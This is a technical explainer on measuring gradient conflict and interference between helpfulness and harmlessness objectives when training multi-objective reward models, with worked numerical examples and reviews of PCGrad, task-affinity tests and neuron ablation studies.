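For the locked-out user, the helpfulness label favors Answer A and the harmlessness label favors Answer B. If the two heads are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine between them is 0.8 and the cosine between their gradients is −0.8. If the heads are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the cosine between them is −0.32 and the cosine between their gradients is +0.32. In the second case, a single change to the representation can increase both A's lead on helpfulness and B's lead on harmlessness. A reward model can therefore learn a real trade-off without conflicting gradients if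 its heads respond to different features of the text.

New heads usually start with random weights. In a representation with thousands of numbers, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the cosine at this level starts close to 0 whatever the labels are. A measurement at the start of training is therefore weak evidence of whether the dimensions will conflict later.

For heads trained by regression, each dimension's gradient is proportional to the error $e$ (the predicted score minus the rating) times the head's weights $w$. For one response, the inner product of two dimensions' gradients therefore has the same sign as $e_1 e_2 (w_1 \cdot w_2)$. Suppose $w_1 \cdot w_2$ is positive and the model predicts 3 on both dimensions. If the ratings are 4 and 2, the gradients conflict. If the ratings are 4 and 3.5, they agree, because both predictions are too low.

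These rules hold exactly for gradients at the representation. The trunk's parameters affect some parts of the representation more strongly than others, which can change the sign. With heads of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the products of the matching weights are −2 and 1, which add up to −1. If the parameters affect the second number in the representation twice as strongly as the first, the second product counts four times as much, and the sum becomes +2. A batch also mixes many pairs, so the gradient for one dimension on one pair is compared with the gradient for another dimension on a different pair. The choice between the two kinds of gradient also matters in practice, because LibMTL, a library for training networks on several tasks, can use gradients at the representation for some methods but stops with an error if a user tries this with Yu and colleagues' method for removing conflicts.

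Comparing the heads' directions is still a useful first check that takes little compute, because it requires no gradients. The *reward-lens* software can extract the directions of all 19 of ArmoRM's heads and compute the cosines between them. It labels a pair of directions as aligned above 0.5, orthogonal between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict below −0.3. In the published test, the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosines of 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork. Because Skywork has only one head, the test derived these directions from differences between the models' internal representations of contrasting answers. The cosines describe the geometry of finished models and don't measure conflict during training.

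### When a conflict harms a dimension

Training normally updates the trunk using the sum of the gradients, and this update may improve two dimensions even if their gradients conflict. This is easier to see with directions of improvement, which are the loss gradients with their signs reversed. Reversing both gradients doesn't change the cosine between them.

Suppose that helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (3, 1) and harmlessness in the direction (−1, 2). The cosine between these gradients is −0.14, so they conflict. Their sum gives the step (2, 3). A small step improves each dimension approximately in proportion to the inner product of the step and that dimension's gradient. The inner product is 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, so both improve.

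Suppose the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 0.5) instead. The cosine is −0.71 and the summed step is (2, 1.5). The step's inner product is 7.5 with the helpfulness gradient and −1.25 with the harmlessness gradient, so this update makes harmlessness worse.

The effect on the second dimension is

$$g_2 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = \lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert \cos(g_1, g_2) + \lVert g_2\rVert^2$$

which is negative when

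$$\cos(g_1, g_2) < -\frac{\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert}$$

In the first example, the limit is −0.71, and the cosine of −0.14 is well above it. In the second, the harmlessness gradient is shorter, which raises the limit to −0.35, and the cosine of −0.71 is below it. Since a cosine can't be lower than −1, a small summed step can harm only the dimension with the shorter gradient. If the gradients have equal lengths, it harms neither.

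Weighting the losses changes the lengths of their gradients but not the cosine between them. In the second example, doubling the weight on harmlessness turns its gradient into (−2, 1) and the summed step into (1, 2). The step's inner product with the original harmlessness gradient is then zero, so the step no longer hurts the harmlessness objective, although the cosine is still −0.71. A report of gradient cosines should therefore include the gradient lengths and loss weights.

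With more than two dimensions, the same test compares each dimension's gradient with the gradient of the total loss. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as a negative inner product between the two. This definition identifies dimensions that a small update would harm, whereas two dimensions whose gradients have a negative cosine may both be unharmed by the update.

All of this applies only to small steps. If the loss surface curves sharply, a larger step can do harm that the gradients don't predict. In the first example, the summed step has a squared length of 13. If the curvature of the harmlessness objective along that step is 10, a step of size $\eta$ improves harmlessness by about $4\eta - 65\eta^2$. Harmlessness then improves by about 0.03 when $\eta = 0.01$ but worsens by about 0.25 when $\eta = 0.1$. *Gradient Surgery* argues that conflicting gradients aren't harmful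 on their own, and that they do damage when they coincide with high curvature and a large difference in gradient length.

### Averages over several dimensions

Many papers summarize the results for several dimensions as one average cosine. This average can't be strongly negative if there are many dimensions, because they can't all point away from each other. To see why, shorten or lengthen each of the $n$ gradients to length 1 and add them up. The squared length of the sum is $n$, from each gradient's inner product with itself, plus the cosines of all ordered pairs. If the average cosine is $\bar{c}$, then

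$$n + n(n-1)\,\bar{c} \geq 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \bar{c} \geq -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The lowest possible average is −1 for two dimensions, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and −0.06 for ArmoRM's nineteen. An average of −0.2 therefore indicates mild conflict between two dimensions but close to the worst possible conflict among five.

An average can also hide a single conflicting pair. Four dimensions form six pairs, so if one pair has a cosine of −0.6 and the other five have 0.1, the average is about −0.02, which looks like no relationship. Printing the full table of cosines avoids both problems.

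Another summary measures how much length the gradients lose when averaged. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, calls this cancellation and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{length of the average gradient}}{\text{average length of the gradients}}$$

Cancellation is 0 when all the gradients are the same and 1 when they cancel completely. Some cancellation occurs even without conflict: two unrelated gradients of equal length have a cancellation of 29%. Sadrieh trained a language model on several phrasings of each instruction and computed one gradient per phrasing. The average cosine between gradients was 0.543 and the cancellation was 19.7%. Five gradients of equal length with all their cosines at 0.543 would have a cancellation of about 20%, so here the measure adds little to the cosine.

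### Separating conflict from noise

A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Noise in a space with billions of dimensions points in a nearly random direction, so it adds almost nothing to the inner product of two independent gradients. But it makes both gradients longer, which moves their cosine towards 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that the very large number of parameters in language models makes gradient directions particularly noisy.

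The remedy is to measure the noise first. Take two independent batches for the same dimension and compute the cosine of their gradients. Without noise it would be 1. Its actual value, the reliability $r_i$, estimates the share of the gradient's squared length that is signal. A corrected cosine between two dimensions is then

$$\frac{\text{measured cosine}}{\sqrt{r_1\, r_2}}$$

Suppose the gradients of two helpfulness batches have a cosine of 0.04, those of two harmlessness batches have a cosine of 0.09, and those of a helpfulness batch and a harmlessness batch have a cosine of −0.03. The correction gives −0.03/√(0.04 × 0.09) = −0.03/0.06 = −0.5, a substantial conflict, even though the uncorrected cosine is close to zero. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed the same correction for correlations between unreliable measurements.

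Corrected values can be very uncertain. If the measured cosine could be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.01, the corrected one could be anywhere from −0.83 to −0.17, even if the reliabilities were known exactly. With too few batches, the result may fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The two dimensions should also use separate batches, because gradients from the same responses share some of their noise, and the formula then no longer applies.

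Larger batches reduce the noise and so change the uncorrected cosine, even when the reward model stays the same. With batches 24 times as large, the reliabilities in this example would rise from 0.04 and 0.09 to about 0.50 and 0.70, and the uncorrected cosine would change from −0.03 to −0.30. Uncorrected cosines from studies with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable.

Noise also affects the test for harm because it inflates the gradients' lengths. If both measured gradients have length 1, the signal in them has lengths of √0.04 = 0.2 for helpfulness and √0.09 = 0.3 for harmlessness. A small update would then harm helpfulness on average only if the corrected cosine were below −0.2/0.3, or about −0.67. It is −0.5, so the update would still improve both dimensions on average.

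A test for conflict between dimensions also needs a baseline comparison of gradients within a dimension. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared gradients between vision tasks, such as identifying objects and estimating distances, and between images within one task. Gradients conflicted in both comparisons, sometimes more strongly between images, but their lengths differed more between tasks. A negative cosine between the gradients of single examples is therefore weak evidence that two dimensions are incompatible.

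The share of negative cosines should also be compared with the roughly 50% expected from unrelated gradients. *AMPED* reports that the gradients for exploration and skill diversity had a negative inner product in 78% of samples for one simulated robot and in more than 99.9% for two others. Against that baseline, 78% is a weaker result than it may seem. The share also doesn't measure how strongly the gradients conflict, since a cosine of −0.001 counts as much as one of −0.9.

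A cosine near 0 between two objectives' gradients can mean that the objectives are unrelated or that the gradients are mostly noise. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained policies on several rewards and found mostly non-negative cosines that approached 0 during training. They take this as a sign that the objectives were only weakly connected. Noise would produce the same pattern, because gradients tend to shrink during training while much of the noise remains.

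### Positive cosines that don't show agreement

Gradients can also look more alike than the dimensions are. If all the examples push the trunk in a common direction, that direction may dominate every gradient. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Without the shared first component, they would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically for language models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each task's gradient is an average over examples, so a direction shared by all the examples remains and keeps the cosine between gradients positive, even for unrelated tasks. In reinforcement learning with advantages that sum to zero within each group of responses, the shared direction cancels.

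This may explain some of the high cosines in language-model training. In *PiKE*, Li and colleagues trained one model on six languages and another on six kinds of English text. Cosines started high and fell during training. They seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages, and were higher for similar languages such as English and German. They stayed mostly positive between kinds of English text.

The loss function should affect the measured similarity between gradients in a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, anything that affects both responses' scores equally cancels. Under regression it doesn't, so a shared gradient direction can survive whenever the predictions are too high or too low on average. A possible control is to shuffle the labels for one dimension among the examples and recompute the cosine. Any similarity that remains doesn't come from how the labels were matched to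 particular responses.

### Which layers to include

The cosine between two gradients over all of a trunk's layers mostly reflects the layers where the gradients are longest. Suppose that in one layer both gradients have length 10 and a cosine of 0.2, while in another both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.9. The cosine over both layers is 0.19, even though the gradients conflict strongly in the second.

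Several studies therefore measure each part of the network separately. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) maps the cosines layer by layer, with separate maps for the two main kinds of component in each layer, and lists the components with the strongest conflict. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) goes further and compares safety and usefulness gradients in each attention head, a small unit inside the trunk that has nothing to do with the heads that produce scores. It rescales the cosine to

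$$\frac{1 - \cos(g_\text{safe}, g_\text{util})}{2}$$

so that 0 means full agreement, 0.5 no relationship and 1 complete opposition. On this scale a cosine of −0.14 becomes 0.57. The paper uses a separate measure for how much each attention head matters, since the cosine ignores length.

In Sadrieh's experiments, the gradients for different phrasings were least aligned in the early layers. In the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was 0.27 lower in the first layers than in the last. Sadrieh suggests that early layers process the surface wording of a prompt more than later layers do. That explanation is specific to phrasings, so dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness may well conflict in other layers.

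Testing many layers also produces some low cosines by chance. Checking whether the same layers have the lowest cosines on fresh batches would distinguish stable conflicts from chance results.

### Adam changes the direction of the step

Developers rarely apply the summed gradient directly. Most use Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradients and divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. This shrinks the steps for parameters with large gradients and changes the direction of the whole update.

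Adam's rescaling can change whether a step makes a dimension worse. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 0.5) summed to a step of (2, 1.5), which made harmlessness worse. If Adam divides the first number by 10 and the second by 1, the step becomes (0.2, 1.5). Its inner product with the harmlessness gradient is 0.55, so harmlessness improves. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) summed to a step of (2, 3), which improved both dimensions. If Adam divides only the second number by 10, the step becomes (2, 0.3). Its inner product with the harmlessness gradient is −1.4, so harmlessness gets worse.

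A developer who trains with Adam can account for this by dividing each number in both gradients by the square root of Adam's divisor before computing the cosine and the lengths. The rule for harm then applies to the rescaled gradients. For the pair with a cosine of −0.71, divisors of 10 and 1 change the cosine to +0.25. The calculation leaves out Adam's running average of past gradients, so it describes the effect of the current batch, not the whole update.

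Elich and colleagues show mathematically that Adam is partly insensitive to loss scale. Multiplying the total loss by 10 leaves Adam's steps essentially unchanged. Multiplying only the harmlessness loss by 10 still changes the direction of the trunk's update, because Adam rescales the summed gradient rather than each loss's gradient separately.

### Counting opposite signs

Adam evens out step sizes, so the sign of each parameter's gradient matters more than it would otherwise. Sadrieh measured sign conflict, the share of parameters for which at least two gradients have opposite signs. It was 57.2% in the smaller model, even though every pair of phrasings had an average cosine of at least 0.29.

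These figures are compatible. If two gradients have a cosine of 0.543 and their entries are roughly normally distributed, the expected conflict rate, $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, is 32% of parameters. With three such gradients, the share of parameters with any sign disagreement rises to 48%, and it keeps rising as more are added. A sign conflict rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of gradients compared, as does a rate of "any conflict" between labels.

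The measure also gives tiny entries the same weight as large ones. For example, the gradients (10, 0.1, −0.1) and (10, −0.1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but they have opposite signs for two of their three parameters. If those small entries are only noise, the sign conflict they produce is also noise.

### PCGrad

PCGrad, Yu and colleagues' method for removing conflicts, checks the cosine of each pair of gradients before every update. If it is negative, the method corrects the first gradient with the formula

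$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2$$

and does the same for $g_2$. It then adds up the results. With more than two gradients, it compares each one with the others in random order.

For the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 0.5), the corrected versions are (1, 2) and (−0.25, 0.75), and their sum is (0.75, 2.75). Here are the first-order improvements from a small step, with and without the correction:

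| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.5 | −1.25 | 6.25 |
| PCGrad | 5.0 | 0.63 | 5.63 |

PCGrad keeps harmlessness from getting worse, but it gives up some helpfulness and the total improvement is slightly smaller. It also changes the update for (3, 1) and (−1, 2), where the plain sum already improved both, because it acts whenever the cosine is negative. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the correction removes both completely, and training can stop before reaching the lowest total loss. According to *Gradient Surgery*, this is unlikely in practice because each batch is noisy.

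The paper also proves when a PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than a plain one. The curvature has to be high, the step has to be large enough, and the cosine must be no higher than

$$-\frac{2\,\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2}$$

The pair with a cosine of −0.71 meets this condition because its cosine is below its limit of −0.63. The pair with a cosine of −0.14 doesn't, since its limit is −0.94. When the gradients differ in length, this limit is always lower than the one for harm, so an update can harm a dimension even if the condition isn't met.

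In the original experiments, one shared network trained with PCGrad reached an accuracy of 71% on a test with 20 groups of images, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. In simulation, a shared network learned all ten robot tasks with PCGrad, but fewer than half without it.

Later comparisons are less favorable to PCGrad. Elich and colleagues repeated a small demonstration problem from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, which introduced the rival method CAGrad. The original demonstration used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and only CAGrad reached the best solution. At a learning rate of 0.1, a plain sum of the losses reached it within 709 steps, compared with 802 for CAGrad and 34,175 for PCGrad. In the *PiKE* experiments, PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the data, as expected when there are few conflicts to remove, but it had to store a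 separate gradient for each task.

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad for training language models directly on preference pairs. CAGrad corrects the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients to maximize the gain for whichever objective improves least, while keeping the update close to that sum. They found that this correction can move the update too far towards an objective that the user gave little weight, so their version caps each objective's weight in the correction at the user's weight. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, the capped version uses 0.3 and 0.2. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarization and safety tasks.

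A plain sum with well-chosen settings is the right baseline for any of these methods, because changing the weights or the learning rate can also remove harm. Showing that scores have improved requires a test on new preference pairs, because lower gradient conflict does not prove it.

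## Testing whether training on one dimension damages another

Gradients show which way two dimensions push a shared trunk, but developers have to train a model and measure the result to find out whether either dimension's predictions get worse. They can take one training step for one dimension and measure the change in the other's loss. They can train a reward model on one dimension alone and test it on the other's preference pairs. Or they can train a model on both dimensions and compare it with models trained on each alone.

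### Looking one step ahead

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed the one-step test for image-recognition networks that learn many tasks. The tester saves the parameters, updates the trunk with the gradient of dimension $i$ alone, leaves the heads as they were, and recalculates the loss on dimension $j$. The affinity of $i$ for $j$ is

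$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\theta - \eta\, g_i)}{L_j(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trunk's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_i$ for the gradient. A positive value means that the step for $i$ also lowered the loss on $j$, and a negative value means that it raised it. The tester then restores the saved parameters, continues the normal training, and averages the affinity over many steps.

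If the helpfulness gradient is (3, 1) and the harmlessness gradient is (−2, 2), their inner product is −4. A step of size 0.01 for helpfulness then raises the harmlessness loss by about 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If that loss was 0.40, the affinity is −0.10. A step of the same size for harmlessness raises the helpfulness loss by about the same amount, because for small steps the change depends only on the step size and the inner product. If the helpfulness loss was 0.50, the affinity is −0.08. The two affinities differ only because the starting losses differ, so a gap between them is weak evidence that one dimension does more damage than the other, unless the steps are large enough for curvature to matter.

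*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a version that avoids recalculating the loss by comparing the gradient for $j$ with the parameter change actually made for $i$, then dividing by the loss on $j$. According to the paper, averaging over the whole run is crucial because the score varied so much from step to step.

Fifty and colleagues used affinity to decide which tasks should share a network. On a large set of indoor scenes, the grouped networks had a test loss 10.0% lower than a single network trained on all the tasks. They also point out that higher affinity doesn't guarantee a lower loss after joint training, even for very simple loss functions.

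An example with one parameter shows how measuring affinity at a single step can mislead. Suppose the harmlessness loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$, the helpfulness loss is $(\theta - 3)^2$, and training starts at $\theta = 0$. A step of size 0.1 for helpfulness moves $\theta$ to 0.6 and cuts the harmlessness loss from 1 to 0.16, which is an affinity of +0.84. But joint training ends at $\theta = 2$, where the harmlessness loss is back to 1, while training on harmlessness alone would have brought it to 0. At $\theta = 2$, the same test gives an affinity of −0.44. Averaging affinity over the run would hide this change from positive to negative, so it is better to report affinity at several checkpoints.

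### Scoring the other dimension's pairs

Cross-scoring needs no joint training. The tester trains one reward model on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, then measures the pairwise accuracy of each on the other's pairs. Accuracy near 50% means what the model learned for one dimension doesn't help it predict the other. Higher accuracy means the two dimensions often favor the same answers. Accuracy well below 50% means the model usually picks the answer that the other dimension labels as worse. How far below 50% is meaningful depends on the number of pairs, because random guessing has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 pairs and 1.6 for 1,000.

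Meta's two reward models for Llama 2 each scored above 50% on the other's pairs, but each had trained on some of the other's data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each specialised model on only one kind of data and combined the two kinds only for the mixed models. They tested all 54 of these small reward models on 25 tasks from RewardBench, its harder successor RewardBench 2, and RM-Bench. The table gives average accuracies for some of these tasks and for all the tasks of each kind.

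| Task | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval easy: a strong model's answer against a weak model's | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval hard: the same, with other models | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar neighbor: the worse answer fits a similar but different request | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests, where a refusal is better | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
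| XSTest, where a refusal is better | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, where an answer is better | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tasks | 43.9% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tasks | 70.8% | 30.5% | 60.6% |

The easy AlpacaEval task has 100 pairs, so the harmlessness model's accuracy of 17.8% is more than six standard errors below chance. The model has learned something related to helpfulness, but it usually gives the better answer the lower score, so choosing the lower-scored answer in every pair would be right 82.2% of the time.

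XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that only sound unsafe, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The harmlessness model preferred the refusal to the answer in 98.7% of pairs with unsafe prompts and 94.2% of pairs with safe ones. The helpfulness model nearly always preferred the answer. Averaged over the two XSTest tasks, their accuracies were 52% and 51%, about the same as chance. The mixed model reached 75%, because it preferred refusals much more often for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. On these prompts, only the mixed model had learned when to refuse, although the harmlessness model was more accurate on the unsafe prompts and the helpfulness model on the safe ones.

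The harmlessness model also did much better than the helpfulness model on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good superficially. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading answers. Reversed preferences would explain the result equally well. A model that gives helpful-looking answers lower scores will be right when the worse answer looks more helpful and wrong on ordinary pairs. The harmlessness model's accuracies follow this pattern.

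Cross-scoring measures how opposed two sets of preferences are, but opposed preferences don't necessarily interfere with each other in training. A reward model large enough to learn both might rank both kinds of pairs well.

### Comparing joint and separate training

The most direct test is to train one reward model on a single dimension, such as helpfulness, and another on both dimensions, then compare their accuracies on new pairs. The result also depends on how much data and how many updates each run gets. If both runs have the same number of updates, the mixed run sees fewer helpfulness pairs, and any drop in helpfulness accuracy may come from having less data. If the mixed run sees all the data for both dimensions, it has more updates in total. Either choice is reasonable, but a report should state which one it used.

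Both runs also need equally careful tuning. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) studied how much translation models' results depended on which learning rates were tried. Searching only three widely spaced rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random start. So an apparent interference of 2 points could just mean that the learning rate suited one run better than the other.

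The two models should be tested on the same pairs, because the reliability of the difference in their accuracy depends on how many pairs they disagree on. Suppose the single-dimension model is right on 720 of 1,000 pairs and the mixed model on 690. If they disagree on 130 pairs, the single-dimension model is right on 80 of these and the mixed model on 50. If the models were equally accurate, each would be right on about 65, with a standard error of 5.7, so 80 is 2.6 standard errors too high. If they disagree on 430 pairs, split 230 to 200, the accuracy gap is still 3 points, but 230 is only 1.4 standard errors above an even split. This calculation covers chance in the selection of pairs. Measuring the effect of chance in training requires training each model from several random starts.

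Testing one loss weight may not be enough either. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak negative transfer, where adding a second task lowers accuracy on the first at a particular weight, from strong negative transfer, where it does so at every weight. If adding harmlessness data lowers helpfulness accuracy by 3 points at a weight of 1 but raises it by 1 point at a weight of 0.2, the dimensions are compatible and the weight of 1 was too high.

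On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, all six of Tanwar and Atanasova's networks showed interference. The mixed models were tested on both kinds of pairs, so the natural comparison is with the average score of the two specialised models.

| Network | Average of the specialised models | Mixed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
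| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The loss shrinks steadily with size in the SmolLM2 family, to 1 point for the largest model. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, although the mixed version of GPT-2 large gave unusually variable results. All these models are tiny by current standards. Tanwar and Atanasova updated every parameter so that they could study the models' internals, and doing this with larger models would have taken too much compute.

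An earlier study suggests that the conflict weakens as reward models grow. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), the Anthropic researchers who collected the preference pairs, reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in both their reward models and the policies trained with them. Larger reward models, however, were better at both kinds of pairs at once, and the proportions of the two kinds in the training data mattered less. The largest had 52 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest SmolLM2. The losses of up to 6 points in Tanwar and Atanasova's networks are therefore a poor guide to what a large reward model would lose.

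On the benchmark tasks, mixed training lowered average accuracy by about 1 point for helpfulness and 10 points for harmlessness. The data mix may partly explain the difference, since nearly three quarters of Anthropic's pairs concern helpfulness. The effect also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 41.6% on dangerous requests, but rose from 5.8% to 63.9% on the XSTest prompts that should be answered.

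### What "retention" measures

Tanwar and Atanasova also propose a measure of how much the mixed model keeps of what the specialised models knew. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

The average was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which the paper describes as low. It was above 0.93 on the easy and hard AlpacaEval tasks and about 0.24 on two of the adversarial LLMBar tasks.

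The baseline for these numbers is the retention that random guessing would achieve. On tasks made of pairs, this is 0.5, because guessing would be right on half of the pairs that either specialised model gets right. It would be lower on tasks that require choosing the best of several responses, such as those in RewardBench 2. The two averages combine both kinds of task, so they can't be compared with a single chance level.

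Retention also adds little information beyond accuracy when the specialised models have opposite preferences. If one model always picks the first answer and the other always picks the second, exactly one of them is right on each pair. The denominator then includes the whole test, and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The results on the XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal come close to this, with a retention of 0.864 and an accuracy of 86.1% for the mixed model. On such a task, a mixed model could reach a retention of 1 only by being right on every pair, which neither specialised model managed.

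The low figures for LLMBar don't necessarily mean the mixed model lost an ability, either. The harmlessness model was right on most of those pairs, perhaps because its preferences were reversed, and a model that also learned helpfulness would probably get them wrong.

The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than those of the specialised models, even on pairs it ordered correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, smaller gaps between scores mean less confident predictions, so accuracy alone understates the effect of mixed training.

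### Inside the mixed models

To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons. A neuron is a unit inside the network that produces one number, its activation, for each piece of input. For each specialised model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. They then ablated these neurons, meaning they set their activations to zero, and repeated the tests.

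Ablating the harmlessness model's neurons lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal. Its accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the prompts that deserve an answer and from 17.8% to 35.4% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs. Ablating the helpfulness model's neurons lowered its AlpacaEval accuracy from 87.4% to 69.0% and raised its accuracy on dangerous requests from 0.2% to 14.1%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the ablated neurons in each model support that model's own dimension and suppress the other.

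Ablation may simply have made the scores noisier, which would explain much of this. Noise pushes accuracy towards 50%, so it would raise any accuracy that started below 50%, and every one of these accuracies did move towards 50%. The selected neurons do matter, since removing randomly chosen ones did less damage, but the gains on the opposite dimension don't show that the neurons had a separate suppressing role. The effect also varied widely between networks. Average accuracy on the harmlessness tasks fell by 24 points in the largest SmolLM2 harmlessness model but hardly changed in GPT-2 large.

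About 50% of the neurons selected for at least one of the two dimensions were selected for both, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. Some of this overlap may come from the shared starting network, in which certain neurons could be highly active on any text.

Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons selected for only one dimension lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Some of this difference is due to the number of neurons ablated, because with a 50% overlap the shared group is about twice as large as either of the other groups.

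The best evidence that the dimensions compete for the same neurons comes from activation patching. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from a specialised model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. They did this once with the helpfulness model and once with the harmlessness model. A task scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

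| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Selected for one dimension only | +0.38 | −0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with one dimension only | 0.00 | +0.02 |

On harmlessness tasks, the two patches to the shared neurons usually had opposite effects, while patching random neurons did not produce this pattern. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were all close to zero. The evidence that the shared neurons hold incompatible information therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tasks.

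A stronger test would change the training and not just the finished model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models with 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Training on one task usually made the model worse at the other, and the loss was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. When the researchers froze the shared components and trained only the rest, the model lost less performance. The same experiment on a reward model would show how much of the interference passes through the shared neurons.

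### Do conflicting gradients predict damage?

Training several reward models to measure interference takes a lot of compute. If the gradient cosine predicted interference, one run would be enough. *Gradient Surgery* made this seem plausible, because using PCGrad to remove gradient conflicts greatly improved the performance of its simulated robots. Two studies in 2022 cast doubt on the value of removing conflicts.

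*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several rival methods with a plain sum of the losses, on three image datasets and on simulated robots. Every method got standard protections against overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the ten robot tasks where PCGrad had originally done well, the plain sum matched it once the researchers had stabilised training, partly by rescaling the rewards. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week.

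A method called GradDrop randomly deletes gradient entries where different tasks have opposite signs. As a control, Kurin and colleagues deleted entries at random without looking at the signs, and got closely matching results on a dataset of faces. GradDrop's benefit on that dataset seems to come from the randomness, which reduces overfitting, rather than from resolving conflicts.

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the share of training data for each language and plotted the trade-offs. PCGrad and the other specialised methods only achieved trade-offs that a fixed mixture could also achieve. Calculating separate gradients for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that computing time for a larger model improved translation into both languages.

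Both studies show that removing conflict rarely helps, but conflict could still be harmful, because a method that removes it might prevent one kind of damage and cause another. Later work therefore compared cosines with accuracy directly.

Jiang and colleagues started from the same half-trained image model, took one training step on the main task and an added task together, and measured the change in accuracy on held-out images. They repeated this with different added tasks. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was only weakly related to the change in accuracy, and the damage was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. They got similar results when the added task was a standard penalty on large parameters. This penalty pulls parameters towards zero, so its gradient often opposes the main task's, but it can improve predictions on new images because it keeps the model from fitting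 noise in the training data. Damage was more likely when the added data made the training set less like the test set.

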